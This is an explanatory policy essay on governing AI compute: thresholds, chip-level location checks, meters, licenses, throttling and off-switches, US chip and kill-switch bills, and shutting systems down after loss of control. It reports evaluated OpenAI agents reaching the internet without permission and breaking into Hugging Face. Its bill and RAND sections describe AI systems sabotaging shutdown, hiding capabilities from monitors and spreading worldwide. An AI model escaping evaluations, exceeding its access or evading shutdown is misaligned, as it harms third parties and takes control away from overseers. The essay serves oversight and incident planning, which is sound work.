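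A threshold on inference compute would address reasoning models, but a model's total inference compute mostly reflects its popularity. A chatbot with 100 billion active parameters and 500 million users, each having ten 1,000-token exchanges a day, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. An agent that generated 100 million tokens while looking for a way into a power grid would use about as much compute as the chatbot uses in two seconds. A threshold on the compute spent on one task would target such uses more directly, but someone would have to observe each task and decide where it began and ended.

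A threshold on a company's total compute seems more practical. It would count experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and inference, so a company could not avoid it by splitting its work across several models or sites. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal partly takes this approach by exempting developers below certain levels of revenue and spending. Such a threshold identifies the companies likely to discover new dangers first, but it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model, so it can't replace rules based on what a model can do.

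Pachocki proposes limiting loss instead of compute. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient pretraining would not undermine this limit, because any improvement that reduced loss would count no matter how little compute it used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The proposal could help a few cooperative companies slow down together, but it would not reveal a developer that never reported its loss.

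### Using the delay

Most of these repairs only lengthen the delay before a capability spreads, so much depends on what defenders do in that time. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers test for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. Developers can then use their newest models to help protect others, as in Project Glasswing.

The time available for repairs is shorter than the formula suggests, because the count starts when a model acquires a dangerous ability, not when someone notices it. If others need ten months to catch up and the developer takes six months to discover the ability, only four months remain. Thorough early testing can therefore help as much as a considerably stricter limit on hardware.

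Better models also help defenders less in some fields than in others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, although many owners install it late. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They suggest controlling what an attacker would need besides the model, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Those controls would keep working after the model became cheap to train, but governments would need to introduce them by then.

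## Limits built into the chips

An export license controls a sale, but it can't stop the buyer from moving the chips afterward. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it had to search warehouses for 50,000 of its own chips. Ansari points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice if it crosses a border, but provide no way to do either. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could fill this gap. They are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) that report, verify or limit how the chip is used.

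Ansari divides such measures into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring collects information, such as where a chip is or how many operations it has performed. Verification lets a developer prove a claim about its work to someone who doesn't trust it. Enforcement limits what the chip can do. Monitoring could reveal a smuggled chip in Shenzhen but would leave it running at full speed, while enforcement could make it useless.

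### Checking where a chip is

The most practical location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the round trip took.

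A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner has permission to use the chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through optical fiber. Radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes Shenzhen.

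A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delays. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from either city. It is also hard to confirm a chip's location near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip was not across the border.

Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could run the check. On its own, a failed check shows only that a chip did not answer in time, possibly because it was broken, unplugged or smuggled. Some proposals add a "region lock" that disables a chip if its location can't be verified.

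Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. A data center in Malaysia that rents its chips to a Chinese company would pass every time. But the check would have been very useful in the Megaspeed case. If the company had been required to keep its chips responding to the check, Nvidia could have had a list of the unresponsive ones within days.

### Counting what a chip does

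A meter would count a chip's operations so that a regulator could compare the total with a compute threshold. Ansari describes three designs. The cheapest reuses counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. This design offers the least protection against a dishonest owner, because engineers made the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that detects intrusion. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip. The third design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion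 transistors. Ansari suspects that protecting the circuits against attacks would make each one larger.

Whoever holds the key that renews the allowance, probably a regulator or the manufacturer, controls how much work the chip can do. When the allowance runs out, the chip could stop or just report this.

A regulator could learn little about a training run from one meter. An H100 working at 40% of full speed for a year performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations, so about 8,000 of them would be needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time. A regulator would have to add up thousands of readings and know which chips had worked together. Even then, the total would not show whether the chips had trained a language model or forecast the weather. Meters would also miss some dangerous changes to existing models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training for less than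 20 cents, using far too little computing for any meter to flag.

Verification could show what the chips were used for. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that even the chip's owner can't read or alter. It can sign a statement about the software it runs, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. The versions on current AI chips can do this for only one chip at a time, according to Ansari, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

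In another method, proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and a verifier repeats a few segments of the training to see whether the results match. Both sides would need a computing cluster they trusted, and researchers have not yet developed a protocol that is both secure and efficient.

### Licenses, restricted links and off-switches

A chip with a licensing mechanism works normally only while it has a current digital license. To renew the license, the chip generates a random number, the licensing authority signs that number with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its circuits. The number changes each time, so an owner can't reuse an old license. In one design, a chip whose license has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold processors with features it unlocks in a similar way, which suggests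 the idea can work commercially.

If licenses last 30 days, a chip stolen at a random point in that period will keep working for another 15 days on average. Shorter licenses would stop stolen chips sooner, but any failure at the licensing authority would then do more harm to lawful owners. The authority also needs another way to learn that a chip has moved, and it can't tell from a renewal request what the chip is doing.

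The Center for a New American Security proposed an operating license for AI chips in 2024. According to Axios, the center said that existing versions of the technology would need better protection and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every cutting-edge chip. Otherwise, buyers could avoid the license by choosing a chip without one.

Restricted links would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips, approved by the manufacturer or a regulator. It could still exchange data with chips outside the group, but only slowly. One proposal would keep that outside traffic below 1 gigabyte per second. This limit would severely slow ordinary training, in which chips exchange data constantly, but would barely slow training in which they exchange data only every few hours.

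Limiting the speed of links between chips could become less effective as distributed training improves. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The restriction also can't stop someone from running a finished model that fits on one group of chips. Nobody has worked out what speed limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing large scientific simulations.

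The most detailed design for an off-switch uses the same small circuits as the third kind of meter. Each circuit controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, and switches it off when the allowance runs out. Like a dead man's switch on a train, the design stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. A smuggler could block a remote stop command by disconnecting the chip, but a disconnected chip with this design would still stop once its allowance ran out. Some designs also destroy part of the chip if they detect an intrusion.

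An off-switch can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a hospital's chip that has lost its connection. Anyone ordering an emergency shutdown would also need to know which chips are running a dangerous model, and an off-switch doesn't provide that information.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Several, such as billing records and export controls, require no change to the chip. The taxonomy gives some mechanisms one rating for a simpler version and another for a more secure version.

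| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches, licenses enforced by the chip |
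| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Link limits in the chip, training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically |

The measures available now mostly collect information or depend on a company's cooperation. Those that would restrain an uncooperative owner, or let rival countries check each other's claims under a treaty, generally still need research. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so some could be too pessimistic if a chipmaker has made unpublished progress.

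Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough chips would have them 4 years after that. If the companies began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every 8 months, it will have fallen about 300-fold by the earlier date. A meter could still be useful then, but a limit chosen today would be far too high.

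Chip manufacturing could also become less concentrated in the meantime. The United States can influence what Nvidia puts in its chips, but it has no such power over Huawei.

### Slowing AI work on a running chip

Switching off a chip is a drastic response to a model that only looks suspicious, and it also stops the chip's other work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose circuits that would slow AI work while leaving most other work alone. An operator could slow a model slightly while investigating it, then slow it further if the evidence against it grew stronger.

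The design takes advantage of how language models use a chip's memory. A model first processes the user's request, handling many tokens at once and reusing the same data, which is much faster with a large cache (fast on-chip memory). The model then generates its answer one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for data, so any extra delay in the cache slows it down.

Ma and Forzani tested four controls in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The table shows the results at the harshest setting, which cuts a resource to an eighth of normal or makes a delay eight times as long. The hardware each control needs is counted in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

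| Control | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | About 5,100 |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% | About 10,700 |
| Slower data flow from the cache | 66% | 19% | About 10,400 |
| Less access to the memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

These additions are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Even the slowest control settled in about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second.

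An 80% loss of speed makes the affected part of a task take five times as long, so the total delay depends on which control the operator picks. Suppose a model spends 1 minute reading a request and 9 minutes writing the answer. Shrinking the cache would mainly slow the reading, so the job would take about 14 minutes instead of 10. It would take about 46 minutes if the operator lengthened the delay, which mainly slows the writing.

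The simulation also included six ordinary programs from fields such as graphics and scientific computing. The controls slowed these much less than they slowed the language model, except for one that relied heavily on the memory inside each core. When Ma and Forzani switched off whole cores instead, nearly every program slowed down.

The results cover running models rather than training them, and nobody has built the circuits into a real chip. The proposal leaves open how to detect a dangerous model. The order to slow down could come from a trusted authority that signed it cryptographically, or from a detector on the chip, which would require a much better understanding of how models work internally. The circuits can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, so they would slow all AI work on the chip.

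Slowing chips down gives investigators more time to respond. If they needed an hour to decide whether an agent was attacking a power grid, an agent running 80% slower could do only about 12 minutes' worth of its normal work while they decided. But ten thousand chips slowed by that much would still do the work of 2,000, which could be enough for a cyberattack.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

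As of December 9, 2026, no US law requires AI chips to report where they are. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025, lets data center operators monitor their chips and could do part of that job. Nvidia says a small program on each server sends data to a cloud service, which also checks cryptographically that nobody has altered the chip's software. According to Wccftech, Nvidia confirmed that the software can indicate which country a chip is in and said it contains no kill switch.

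The chip-tracking technology can help honest operators find missing chips, but installing it is optional, and smugglers have good reason not to. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the effort gained urgency from an indictment a week earlier, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department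 to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

The committee's text might not require any change to the chips. Its definition of a security mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site, and Commerce would choose among them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

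Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when the bill became law. By Ansari's ratings, this would allow software-based location checks but exclude metering and hardware off-switches.

The bill's prospects improved in December. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed it and two related bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote on it that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defense bill takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*,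 2026).

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so some kind of mandate is likely, but it was not yet law on December 9. If the final version keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether they could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about his account. Nvidia's software can already identify the country a chip is in, so Foster's account is easier to believe, at least for a basic location check, though making that check hard to defeat would be more difficult.

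### Tampering and new security holes

The obvious objection to all these designs is that the owner has the chip and can try to disable the limits. Nvidia made its existing security features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they don't protect the chip from someone who can take it apart.

Ansari replies that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, and divides possible attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, which established security methods can largely prevent. Well-funded criminals could attack some chips physically. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on any particular chip, but repeating this on thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. A more serious danger is that a government could secretly weaken the protection on a whole production run at the factory.

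The practical standard is therefore that evasion should cost more than it is worth and leave evidence an inspector could find. Epoch reports a premium for smuggled chips that earns a smuggler at most $25,000 to $50,000 extra on a chip that normally costs $50,000. A lock that cost more than this premium to defeat would wipe out the profit. This reasoning fails if someone finds a flaw in the software, because one discovery could unlock every chip at almost no extra cost. Manufacturers would therefore need to be able to repair the software after selling the chips.

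A control that officials can operate remotely is also a target for hackers. Someone who stole a licensing key could approve smuggled chips, and an attacker who shut down the licensing authority could eventually stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and banks. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses even in well-studied protections, such as the protected area of Intel's processors.

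Designers could reduce the risk by publishing the security circuits so that outsiders could check them, and by dividing control of the key among several parties. But the danger depends mainly on what the key can do. Someone who stole the key to a simple location check could make chips appear to be somewhere else but couldn't turn them off. This is a good reason to start with location checks and demand much stronger evidence of security before adding an off-switch.

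### Surveillance, lost sales and older chips

Critics also worry about surveillance. A country-level location check reveals little about a company that has already told the exporter where its chips will go. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit campaigning for the Chip Security Act, says that checking location with signals protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That seems right for a system that reports only the country, but the law would need to keep officials from demanding more detail later. Meters are more intrusive, because their readings could reveal a developer's commercial plans. Ansari concludes that a system can't offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

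Foreign governments also have reason to object because, if the United States could switch off the chips in their data centers, it could use that power in an unrelated trade dispute. Some designers propose requiring a majority of a group of governments, or all of them, to approve certain actions. Nobody has worked out the details, and Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative even if engineers can make it work.

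Such fears could cost American companies sales, because a foreign buyer might prefer a Chinese chip without American controls. Supporters answer that location checks could increase sales. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the bill, suggests that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a group of companies signed a letter in June 2026 disputing the claim that the bill would hurt American sales.

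Since November, for example, a Malaysian data center company has needed a license to import advanced chips because the US government fears diversion. If location checks could show that the chips had stayed in Malaysia, BIS would have less reason to require the license. But the bill's supporters can't guarantee that BIS would relax its rules, and buyers could end up with both the licenses and the checks. For now, few foreign customers could switch to Huawei anyway, since it can't make enough chips for China.

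The last objection is that new designs do not affect chips already in use, including those that smugglers have taken to China. These chips can keep working for years, and manufacturers cannot add a secure meter or an off-switch to chips they have already sold. Software location checks can run on some existing chips, including the H100. But the committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies to exported or transferred chips, so an owner who never moved its chips might not have to install the checks, and an owner who had smuggled them would refuse to.

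Manufacturers could discourage owners from refusing location checks by making the checks a condition of repairs and software updates. Smuggled chips would still run without Nvidia's support, and they should matter less as better chips appear. Epoch estimates that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 alone will have about 35 times as much computing power as those smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Until location checks are required, each year will add another generation of chips that nobody can track.

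## Shutting systems down after control is lost

A model that gets past its developer's restrictions still needs processors, electricity and usually a network, and somebody owns each of these. Few chips have a built-in off-switch, but every chip stops when it loses power. Cutting off the model's compute is therefore the emergency fallback if AI control fails.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. The list is in rough order of how much harm each shutdown would do to people, starting with the least, so responders would normally shut down data centers first and the power grid last.

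### What responders can still switch off

A model on its developer's own machines is the easiest to stop. The developer can end its jobs, cancel the passwords and keys it uses, block access to its weights and, if necessary, cut power to the building. This may still take several steps, because large AI systems run across many computers and, as Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." How easily a model can be stopped depends more on where it runs than on where it does damage. OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, because the model behind them was running in its own evaluations.

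If the model runs on rented chips, the cloud provider controls the shutdown, and the developer can only ask it to act. The provider can close the account within minutes once it knows which one to close. A model running on stolen capacity takes longer to shut down because there is no customer record and the owner of the chips may not know that anything is wrong. Compute governance can help because a government that already knows where the large clusters are and who rents them can call the right operators without having to search for them first.

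No single owner or government can switch off a system that has spread across many countries, because owners can unplug only their own servers and governments can give orders only on their own territory. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage such an incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Some countries are preparing separately. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

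A partial shutdown is still useful. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running on 8,000 chips in a dozen countries. If operators shut down 95% of the chips, about 50 copies remain, and they can do only a twentieth of the work. The danger could return if those copies got more chips, so the operators would have to keep the restrictions in place while they searched for the remaining copies.

### From the first alarm to a decision

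Gruetzemacher divides the response to an incident into detection, verification, containment, neutralizing the threat, and recovery, much as security teams do for cyberattacks, but the framework covers only the stages after verification. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, studied the earlier stages and found no agreed list of warning signs. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders seldom check.

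A warning is also useless if it doesn't reach someone who can act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission, more than seven weeks before OpenAI began stopping the evaluations.

OpenAI has since clarified its rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI says its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. About an hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause, even if everyone follows the procedure.

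The rule does have the right default, because the activity stops if the responders are still arguing when the time runs out. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down without a human decision, and that it told two House Democrats on September 2 that its engineers were building this capability. Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios.

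Whether to stop on an uncertain alarm depends on what stopping costs. A simple rule is to stop if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If a pause costs $20,000 and the possible attack would do $10 million in damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2%. If responders would have to shut down a whole cloud region at a cost of $1 billion, the same attack would never justify it, and even an attack that did $10 billion in damage would justify it only if p were above 10%.

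Gruetzemacher similarly reasons that drastic measures are warranted only when the incident does about as much damage as the measures themselves would.

| Class | Scale of the response | If an AI is working against people | If the incident is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
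| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting off compute and parts of the network, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdown orders, national limits on compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

An accidental loss of control might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. They act automatically, give people time to investigate and are easy to reset. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. An AI that is deliberately resisting people calls for escalation, in which officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Developers and regulators could install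 circuit breakers now without much political difficulty. But an automatic breaker is generally unsuitable for a class 2 shutdown, since a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

In the first hours, responders may not know which column of the table applies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. In RAND's scenario, AI had taken control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the AI had already spread as widely as in the scenario. This is a reason to plan first steps that make sense whoever is responsible,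 such as isolating the affected systems.

### Stopping the system and starting again

Responders can often revoke a model's access before turning off its power. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. This disrupts customers less than turning off a server, but it protects only systems that check those credentials.

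OpenAI's response in July was also selective. It paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which keeps anyone from starting new copies and preserves the model for investigators.

Someone then has to check that the shutdown worked. Physical evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the suspect system's reports. If an operator cuts power to 5,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt, the data center's electricity use should fall by about five megawatts. A meter can confirm that the chips shut off, but it can't rule out a copy of the system in another building. Investigators need records of who opened or moved the weight files to rule that out.

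Gruetzemacher treats neutralizing the threat as a separate stage because a contained system may still exist. If operators restore power and networks too early, they could lose control again. After an accidental incident, disabling whatever let the systems interact may be enough. Against a hostile system, the only near-certain methods are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, and both are extremely expensive. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a limited "safe mode" while engineers look for remaining problems.

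OpenAI restarted its own work in stages. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and many workloads for its Astra model had still not resumed by August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to more secure environments first. It described the cost and delay as great, although the pause affected no customers.

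Recovery would be much harder if governments had shut down networks or power. Within days, shops could run short of food and hospitals short of medicine, and some of the damage might remain even after repairs. This is one reason Gruetzemacher recommends preparing backup supplies. Another is that leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that their country might not survive, so better preparation would make the threat to shut a system down more credible.

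### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI's procedure is voluntary, and experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) think the company's own policies may already have required it to pause development of the models involved. Lawmakers cite the incident as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

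The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. The posted text is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). U.S. Congress records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on July 23. Its sponsor, Democrat Ted Lieu, said in August that Congress needed to pass it in 2026 (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It had not become law as of December 2026.

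**Companies.** The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting affiliates. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of full speed, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. If the price fell to $1, the threshold would double to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even as better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The secretary could correct for this when updating the definitions of companies and systems, which the bill requires every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* says officials would also decide which incidents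 count, but the bill's posted text does not list incidents among the definitions they must update.

A company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would have 90 days to write the rules and would have to consider also requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, describes the bill as establishing this graduated approach, but the bill's text only requires the secretary to consider it.

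**Triggers.** The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these had happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
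- it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last trigger is extremely broad because it requires no harm. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task to get a better score is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Gruetzemacher would count only incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's definition is wider than Gruetzemacher's, but it still refers to an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

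The exception for testing creates the opposite problem. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident and the June order against Anthropic. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception covers the incident because the company's agents escaped from a structured evaluation. The government would answer that an attack on another company was no longer a test. The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which researchers found before anyone reported damage from it, doesn't clearly fit any of the four triggers either.

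The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this through an audit, inspection or similar review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Its request to the secretary would not suspend the order, and would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days.

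The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $100 million a day could afford it for quite a while, although the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

### If the system has already spread worldwide

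The bill works only if a company still controls the hardware. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the US government could do if no company did and a hostile AI had spread around the world, threatening humanity or the survival of the government. The RAND paper examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice, and finds all of them damaging or unreliable.

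The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. The pulse's field could reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire, which could destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may offer similar protection. The pulse might therefore wreck the power grid that people need but leave the data centers intact. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for an attack and retaliate.

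Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at first, but it would be extremely hard to do. The United States could try to take control of the companies that route traffic between networks, but many of them are abroad. It has more influence over the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run the directory's central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would depend on a directory made for people. Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough, but they exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. Even a successful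 shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to fight the AI with specialized AI. One version would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the hostile system needs, while another would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but highly speculative. A tool independent enough to win might itself escape control, but strict limits might make it lose. The responders' main advantage would be compute, because they could give their tools whole data centers while the hostile system had to find capacity where it could. They would lose that advantage if they had already switched the data centers off.

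Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers, but says they would probably be better than a pulse whenever responders can identify specific targets. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, is more optimistic about preparing in advance. One proposal would give every large power plant a physical shutdown control that software cannot override. But officials would still have to work out which plants to shut down, and Vermeer seems right that prevention is far more important.

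### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Automatic shutdown suits ordinary research runs, even with many false alarms, because a wrongful shutdown does little harm. If a run costs $1 million a day, pausing it for half an hour wastes about $21,000, and the developer can usually continue from a saved copy.

The objection is much stronger when essential services depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to check prescriptions could lose that check without warning. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as businesses build agents into complex systems. A hospital could keep a second supplier or a manual procedure and practice switching to it. An earlier version of the same model is a worse backup because it may have the same fault.

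The Kill Switch Act gives this problem too little weight. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the emergency provision does not repeat that requirement. Even a narrow order can have wide effects, as the June order on Fable 5 showed.

Supporters think a reliable off-switch would encourage adoption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast, arguing that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. His argument is plausible for the technical ability to stop a model, but less so for the government's power to order a stop, because a customer might avoid a model that one official could switch off.

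That power could also be abused for political ends. With a trigger as broad as an unintended goal, a secretary could probably find grounds to act against a company that had angered the president. The same secretary would decide the first appeal while the order remained in force. The bill requires a report to Congress and allows judicial review, which is more protection than Anthropic had in June. But a court might take months, and a company could lose many of its customers by then. A better rule would let an order take effect immediately, so the government could still act quickly in an emergency, but would make it expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

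The bill would also be slow to take effect in an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary could act only after determining that one had occurred. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) instead proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours, so that an agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Even a day is too long if an agent can do serious damage in an hour. The developer or cloud provider will therefore nearly always have to make the initial shutdown, and a government order is more useful when a company refuses or several companies must act together.

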